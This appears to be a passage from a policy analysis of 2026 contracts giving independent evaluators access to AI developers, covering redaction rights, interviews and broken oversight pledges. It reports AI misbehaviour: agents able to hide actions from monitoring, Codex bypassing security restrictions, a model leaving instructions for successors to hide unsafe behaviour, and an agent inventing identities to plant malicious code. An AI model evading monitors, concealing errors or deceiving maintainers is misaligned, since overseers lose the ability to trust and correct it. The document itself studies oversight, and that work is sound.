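Secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking the result, because other evaluators cannot repeat a classified test. A developer could advertise that the government had tested its model without saying what the tests found. After each release, CAISI could publish which version of the model it tested, how long the testing lasted and whether the developer refused any request. This could reduce the problem without revealing any findings.

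## Access contracts between AI developers and independent evaluators

Private evaluators lack a government's leverage, so their access to a frontier company depends on the terms they negotiate with it. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, the best terms went from informal favours to permission to work inside the company and publish without its approval. Under the weakest terms, the company still has final say over what is published.

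### Reports that the company had to approve

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where METR began as a team, test early versions. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangers without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. METR later described its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots. The companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but it had no formal agreement on access.

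Outside testing then became routine at OpenAI. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to test long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking ability. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, that evaluators of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This access largely met one of ARC's two conditions.

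METR has acknowledged that some of its earlier contracts required it to submit evaluation reports for the company's review and approval before publishing them. Someone who read a mild report under such a contract could not know whether a harsher one existed. In Dye's theory, this kind of doubt lets bad results stay hidden.

In May, METR (2026) published a severely critical review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. It found that a survey on model use was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. Anthropic deserves credit for working with a reviewer that might reject its reasoning, but readers cannot tell from one published criticism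 how many others a company has blocked.

### METR's pilot with four companies

For its pilot in February and March 2026, METR negotiated contracts with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave the companies no right to approve the public report. The pilot examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and to non-public information on what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was advancing.

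METR assessed whole companies and did not tie the work to any release, which probably made it easier for the companies to take part. An unwelcome finding could embarrass a company but would not delay a launch, so the company had less to gain from refusing access than it would have shortly before a release.

After the tests, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then chose which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. A company could leave silently until it approved the first piece of that information. It could therefore learn METR's assessment before deciding whether to stay, like the developers in the safety-score example, who left after seeing their results.

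METR has also said that its need for good relations with the companies affected smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor would cut many such claims anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how many were cut or whether a flattering claim with equally weak support would have stayed in.

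METR still published the uncomfortable finding that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. Four companies stayed in the pilot through publication, which counts in the pilot's favour. But the conclusion covered all of them together, and a verdict on a single named company would be a harder test of the same terms. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

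### Three weeks on site at OpenAI

OpenAI took its next steps in the summer, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI counts an investigation of that incident among its work with outside evaluators, and METR published its findings in August. Because such an investigation starts from a known event, the evaluator knows roughly which logs to request, and a company that has already admitted the event has less to hide by refusing. An evaluator looking for undiscovered faults needs broader access.

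From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

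The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get past security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not disclose any redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future.

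There is a good reason to keep the full report private, since a detailed account of a security hole helps anyone who wants to exploit it. That reason weakens once the company has closed the hole. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A right to return for a few days and repeat the attacks would have required little of OpenAI and given readers independent evidence of whether the fixes worked.

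The summary was also late. The evaluators published it on 22 October but had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system even during their visit. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and also found new vulnerabilities, which METR described in an account published in March. In both cases, one or two people needed only three weeks to find faults the company had missed, which is strong evidence that this kind of access is worth having.

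### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three tiers that Anthropic is developing for all its evaluators:

- **Tier one:** the evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
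- **Tier two:** the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions.
- **Tier three:** the evaluator has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in tier two.

METR is in tier three. Anthropic gives six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

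Under these terms, METR can see anything not covered by a listed exception, so Anthropic has to justify a refusal. If the contract instead listed what METR could see, METR would have to justify each request and could not ask for records it did not know existed.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes warrant it. This exception could become important if, for example, a new architecture allowed a model to do more of its reasoning outside the written chain of thought, because evaluators learn much of what they know about a model's intentions by reading that chain.

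Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Because METR has read the redacted passages, its silence gives readers some assurance. In return, METR's team works under binding agreements and keeps its work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

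SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in tier one. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic must approve this review and has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

Caution is understandable, since a careless sentence in this field could help someone build a weapon. But the evaluator now has two reasons to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide whether to publish the review and then whether to grant the promotion. Anthropic could remove the second reason by announcing in advance what a promotion depends on, such as how well the evaluator protected confidential information.

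### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered the four organizations access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These included checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The concern has some basis, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour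 from users.

The agreement names four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. It can look at relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read records of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. This access covers only the claims, models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because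 it is unfavourable.

The limit on periods matters most for the third claim, which concerns everything models have done inside the company. Suppose staff start a million agent sessions a month, and Apollo checks a random 30,000 from one month and finds no attempts at subversion. At 95% confidence, this rules out a rate above about one in 10,000, which would still allow 100 attempts in that month. It would establish nothing about other months. A single example would disprove the claim, but Apollo could confirm it only for the sessions it was able to sample.

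METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it more freedom but a narrower scope. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records. When OpenAI announced the pilots, there was only a preliminary agreement for a further assessment of its monitors, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that the assessment's scope was still under discussion.

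The other two pilots serve different purposes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses such tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. He is right that it does not check the developer's claims, as an audit would, although it may well make the models safer.

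### Whom the evaluators can talk to

OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations have to go on record and that the evaluators work on OpenAI's computers.

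Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

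A list drawn up by the company can defeat the purpose of interviews. Suppose 40 people worked on a release and two of them know that the company skipped a test. If Apollo picked ten people at random, it would have a 44% chance of reaching at least one of the two, but if OpenAI picks the ten, the chance can be zero without Apollo knowing. The right to suggest names helps only if Apollo already has some idea of who knows what. OpenAI could reduce the problem with little effort by giving Apollo the staff list for each project and recording its reasons whenever it turns down a name.

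Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong or out of date, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark. The right to report a refusal makes the rule much better than a veto, since readers can draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

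How much readers can conclude depends on how much Apollo tells them. They learn almost nothing if Apollo writes only that OpenAI declined to attest to one statement, but they know which question to ask next if it adds that the statement concerned whether staff had switched off a monitor. Even then, the interviews are a poor way for an employee to report something the company would rather hide, because the employee has to get onto the interview list and speak on the record, and the company then decides whether to confirm the story.

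### The terms side by side

The table compares four of the arrangements.

| Term | METR's pilot with four companies | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Rogue deployments by internal agents | Monitoring of OpenAI's own agents | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems and people | Most capable internal models; non-public information | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Most internal systems and staff; no customer data, privileged information or, as a rule, architecture | Agreed models, periods and records; approved staff |
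| Duration | One month | Three weeks | End date unclear | Four months |
| Who pays | METR | METR for its own part; Redwood's funding unclear | METR | Unclear |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR notes only what it considers highly relevant | OpenAI may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Approval of publication | None for the report itself | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | None | None for conclusions; attestation or independent proof for what employees say |
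| Early exit | Silent | Unclear | The public knows that the work has begun | The public knows that the work has begun and expects two reports |
| Disputes over redactions or access | METR can object privately or qualify its general statement on redactions | Evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own | METR can challenge redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how limits affect its conclusions |

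The least visible improvement concerns early exit from evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI named their evaluators when the work started, and Apollo announced how long it would stay and what it would publish. Whatever the contracts provide, a missing Apollo report would now be conspicuous, whereas a company's withdrawal from METR's pilot would not have been. Disclosure theory implies that this free announcement is enough to give OpenAI a reason to let the work finish.

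The agreements also define the questions much more clearly than the evidence needed to answer them. Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims, but in early December they disagreed publicly about which records Apollo needed to test them. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as one part of a single model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

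Both descriptions could be accurate, since the largest run is still only part of one model's development. The contract would have prevented much of this argument if it had listed the minimum records Apollo needed to reach a verdict on each claim. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's most useful right under the contract would then be to publish the questions it could not assess.

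### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and pays for its own work at Anthropic. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence. Sacks points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

On 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, attack them to expose flaws and test whether they behave as intended. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

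Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Together, the two companies plan to invest at least $400 million a year. A small part of that would pay for audits of every frontier developer at the highest assurance level, if there were enough qualified auditors.

The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on any one of them. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. In September, Anthropic described the access of Accenture's staff as comparable to an employee's. In October, it said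 that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

The line between evaluator and supplier can be unclear, as Goodfire's case shows. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might be bought by the developer it examines has a conflict of interest, even if it has already refused one offer.

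In all of these arrangements, the developer decided whom to invite. METR funded its own work at Anthropic, but that changes only who pays, and the Gujarat experiment could not show whether who pays matters more than who chooses the evaluator.

### What the evaluators had asked for

Evaluators published their own demands in the weeks before the companies announced their terms. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks developers to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks for several evaluators with different expertise, full editorial control, and openness about methods, access and contract terms.

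METR's funding easily meets these conditions. Accenture's can meet them too, because the letter allows a developer to pay for an evaluation as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This test is weak, because the hope of being hired again was enough to corrupt Gujarat's auditors. A multi-year contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars creates the same incentive on a larger scale.

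On 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms come close to allowing private interviews, since staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, though an employee might doubt that a conversation on company systems is private. Apollo's interviews at OpenAI do not meet METR's proposal, because they are held with approved staff and a formal record is kept.

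Timely publication is hard for everyone. METR's pilot report appeared about two months after testing ended, although no company could block it. The summary of the monitoring exercise at OpenAI took ten weeks. New models can appear several times a year, so after a delay of two months or more, a company may have already replaced the systems described in a report. An evaluator could publish a short notice when it finishes testing, stating only which systems it examined and when the full report will follow.

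Apollo's terms are strongest on transparency about limits. Apollo regards "meta-transparency", its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, as essential to the pilot. Developers can grant this right more easily than deeper access, because it reveals no secrets.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, had also recommended the structure of assessment used in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, in which evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. Each claim must end up supported, refuted or undecided, which makes it hard for either side to hide behind vague language. However, the evaluator has a mandate to examine only the claims on the list. METR is free to set priorities within one training run, so it may find something that nobody thought to deny, but a clean result will be harder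 to interpret.

The same document warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Most of the published terms concern access and publication. Transluce's planned study of how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions comes closest to addressing this warning, but it has to wait until 2027.

### Trade secrets, security and customer data

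Developers have serious reasons for their limits on evaluators. An embedded evaluator can learn how a company trains its models, which is probably worth far more to a rival than to a safety researcher. Companies worry that evaluators could take this information to competitors. METR's staff are unusually well placed to do so, even by accident, because METR has worked with four of the leading developers. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more flexible as the talks went on.

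The easiest limit to justify on evaluators' access is the one on customer data. A hospital that uses Claude has not agreed to let METR read its messages, and METR can assess most risks without them. A limit on privileged legal advice is almost as easy to justify, because a company that shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. But this second limit leaves a gap after an incident, when the lawyers may know the most about what went wrong.

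Security is also a reason for some restrictions, because each extra account with access to internal systems gives attackers another account to steal. Having evaluators work on company devices and in company offices reduces this risk without hiding anything from them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use these measures.

OpenAI also argues that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen these relationships as it learns. This is a fair reason to start small, but it would be more convincing if the company announced what a successful pilot would lead to, so that outsiders could later check whether it followed through.

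Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, because a bank also knows its own risks better than any outsider does. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, so they do not need the bank's invitation and the bank cannot end their visit. The comparison therefore supports the evaluators' case for stronger rights as much as it supports Anthropic's case for letting outsiders in.

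Evaluators reply that assessing a model's risks often involves information the developer wants to keep secret. One person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures and monitors, which an outsider cannot test by querying the model.

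This reply is strongest against rules that control what an evaluator sees or whom it meets, and weaker against rules on what it may publish, because an evaluator can vouch only for secrets it has seen. Developers who fear leaks to rivals can use other protections, such as separate teams inside the evaluator and a waiting period before its staff may join a competitor. These protect trade secrets at least as well as a list of approved interviewees, without letting the developer choose which of its employees the evaluator hears from.

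## How developers acted on their access promises

Several times in 2026, keeping a promise about oversight became a disadvantage for Anthropic or OpenAI. Under the theory, there are three possible explanations when a developer does less than it promised. The developer may have a short horizon and value an immediate gain more than the later benefits of keeping its word. The promise may be too vague for outsiders to check, so breaking it has few consequences. Or circumstances may have changed so much that even a reliable developer would act differently.

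A developer is more likely to have a short horizon if a rival is close behind or a share sale is near. A change of circumstances is more believable if the developer explains it and other developers in the same position respond the same way.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety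 plans and on Anthropic's risk reports.

The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival get ahead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow down together. Amodei said this would give them time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

Critics reply that this requires Anthropic to do little by itself. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the February change "The end of voluntary pauses". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) similarly argues that, in the September essay, the only thing Anthropic does alone is let others watch it, while any real slowdown depends on other companies or governments.

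The February change to Anthropic's policy looks like a result of the race between developers, which makes them give less weight to the long term. It is harder to explain as a response to new circumstances, because Anthropic could foresee strong rivals when it pledged to pause. Such a pledge matters most when a rival is close, since a company is then most tempted to skip safeguards, and the new condition removes the pledge in that situation. Anthropic did change the policy openly, but a company can withdraw a pledge in its own policy whenever it likes, because nobody outside has to agree.

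Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators partly addresses the problem of pausing alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set common standards while they wait for laws, and that evaluators inside each company would make those standards easier to verify. A developer would have less reason to fear slowing down if it could confirm that its rivals had slowed down too.

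### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. The model has looser safeguards than the version on general sale, so that vetted researchers can use it for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test it before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations got access, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

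No published term obliged Anthropic to submit every model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the nearest thing to a promise, an account Anthropic gave in September 2025. Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. This described past practice, so Anthropic could stop without breaking its word, although the institute had reason to expect the access to continue.

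Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that the American government had requested the decision, but nobody had confirmed this. Around the time of the launch, Anthropic had said it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad. The Cabinet Office said the institute still collaborated closely with Anthropic.

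Later that month, the officials' suspicion became more plausible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

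If the official was right, Anthropic may simply have followed its own government's wishes. However, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The official could still be right if American testers finished with Astra first and OpenAI then passed it on. Ticong raises another difficulty, that Anthropic had let the institute test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though access to that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

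The institute's own findings could also explain the decision. Of the 19 incidents it recorded in its July hacking tests, 17 involved Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. A human rejected the code. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside hacking tests.

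That pause would be an innocent reason to withhold the next model from a tester that switches off safeguards, but it would not explain why American organisations received the model. A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report. Only the timing supports this, and METR kept its access after severely criticising Anthropic in May.

A change of circumstances is the best explanation for the models launched on 22 September, because the reported request reached both companies at the same time. It is unclear whether the same explanation applies to Mythos 5.1. Under disclosure theory, Anthropic's silence would normally count against the company, but a government that makes such a request may also ask the company not to discuss it.

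Some outside testing still took place. On 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 launched, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of the model. But METR is an American non-profit, and the British government lost the chance to find faults in time for Anthropic to fix them before release.

### The pledges of 12 September

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei said Anthropic was committing, on its own and immediately, to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. One reason he gave was that Anthropic's own safety documents, though hundreds of pages long, were not enough, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More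 Years to Understand His Models*).

According to Infobae, the essay described giving evaluators desks, badges, company computers, direct contact with employees, and access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Altman replied the same day. The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* quotes him as calling employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". He promised more details soon. His pledge was short, but "the same" referred to a detailed essay, which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's later terms.

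| Pledge of 12 September | Anthropic's terms, announced 15 October | OpenAI's terms, announced 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing presence | METR's team is on site; end date unclear | Four months for Apollo, six weeks on site for Transluce |
| Access like an employee's | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with listed exceptions | Resources that depend on each assessment; no Slack, according to critics |
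| Direct contact with staff | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Apollo talks to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| No editorial control | No veto over METR, but SecureBio needs approval to publish | No veto over Apollo's conclusions, but limits on using what staff say |

Anthropic took 33 days to give one evaluator most of what Amodei had described. It had done much less for other evaluators, including Accenture's Faculty, which it had named in September as its first embedded evaluator.

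OpenAI took 65 days and granted less access. Boise State Public Radio reported that Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, defended the terms by saying that evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Critics answered that OpenAI still decided what mattered. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. It also cited a footnote OpenAI wrote, in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

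OpenAI improved its terms considerably but still fell short of its chief executive's pledge. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Five months later, Apollo could publish its conclusions without that approval.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it requires only that an outside auditor or evaluator assess the company's controls. A company that judges itself by its easiest promise can report success without keeping a harder one. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will treat the pilots as a step toward full access.

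Altman's pledge was vague enough to protect OpenAI, which can describe the pilots as a first phase because "employee-like" has no agreed definition and "soon" has no date. OpenAI has not claimed that circumstances changed after September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings, and a focus on the short term might have played a part. But Anthropic seemed closer to a listing and granted more access, so a coming share sale cannot by itself explain the difference.

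OpenAI may also have worried about lawsuits. California sued it in the week of the November announcement, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. A company that expects such a lawsuit has reason to limit what outsiders write down, although OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

### The dispute over publication

The companies departed further from their pledges during negotiations than in the final terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. One person said Anthropic's talks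 with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

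Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to pressure the companies. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, because a right to approve reports by new evaluators is editorial control. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause is normal in business, but it gives the developer a great deal of power over what the evaluator can publish if the developer also decides what counts as confidential.

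The published pledge probably helped the evaluators, who could point to Amodei's words when Anthropic's negotiators asked for more control. METR could also afford to refuse poor terms. CNBC (2026) reports that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An evaluator that needs its next contract to pay its staff has less room to bargain. Anthropic's explanation, that it trusts evaluators it already knows, is also consistent with these facts.

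### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking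 to METR was my job". He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them can have seen any evidence.

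A company's promise not to punish staff for speaking up is hard to verify, because the company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal and has good grounds to keep the details confidential. METR knows what Korbak told it but not which of OpenAI's internal rules applied, and it would risk losing its access by taking sides.

In a post on X that CNBC quotes, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators will learn less from interviewing employees who are afraid to speak, even if OpenAI had good cause for all three dismissals. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission. The evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions, which had more than 200 signatures by October, asks for protection from retaliation.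 The next section covers the laws that protect whistleblowers.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back, and METR was one of the four evaluators it announced in November. OpenAI had said on 9 October that it would announce agreements with evaluators in the coming weeks, and it did so 38 days later.

### Promises that held

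Anthropic has repeatedly kept its most useful promise by letting METR publish reviews of its risk reports. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. The two most recent cover sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The 20 October review is about misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the 5 November review is about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

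According to Boise State Public Radio, the November review's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development worried people in the field and prompted some to call for new regulation. Anthropic had given METR material it could use to challenge the company's claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, drew on the full text of a report, including five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

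In May METR severely criticised Anthropic's February report, and in October Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. This is a reason to doubt that a harsh report ends an evaluator's access, at least for METR.

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in was more mixed. It invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but planned only a two-day visit. Reuters reports that the visit grew to six days over three trips, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data. The first selection may have been careless rather than deceptive, but either way the researchers noticed the gaps only because they knew enough to tell that something was missing.

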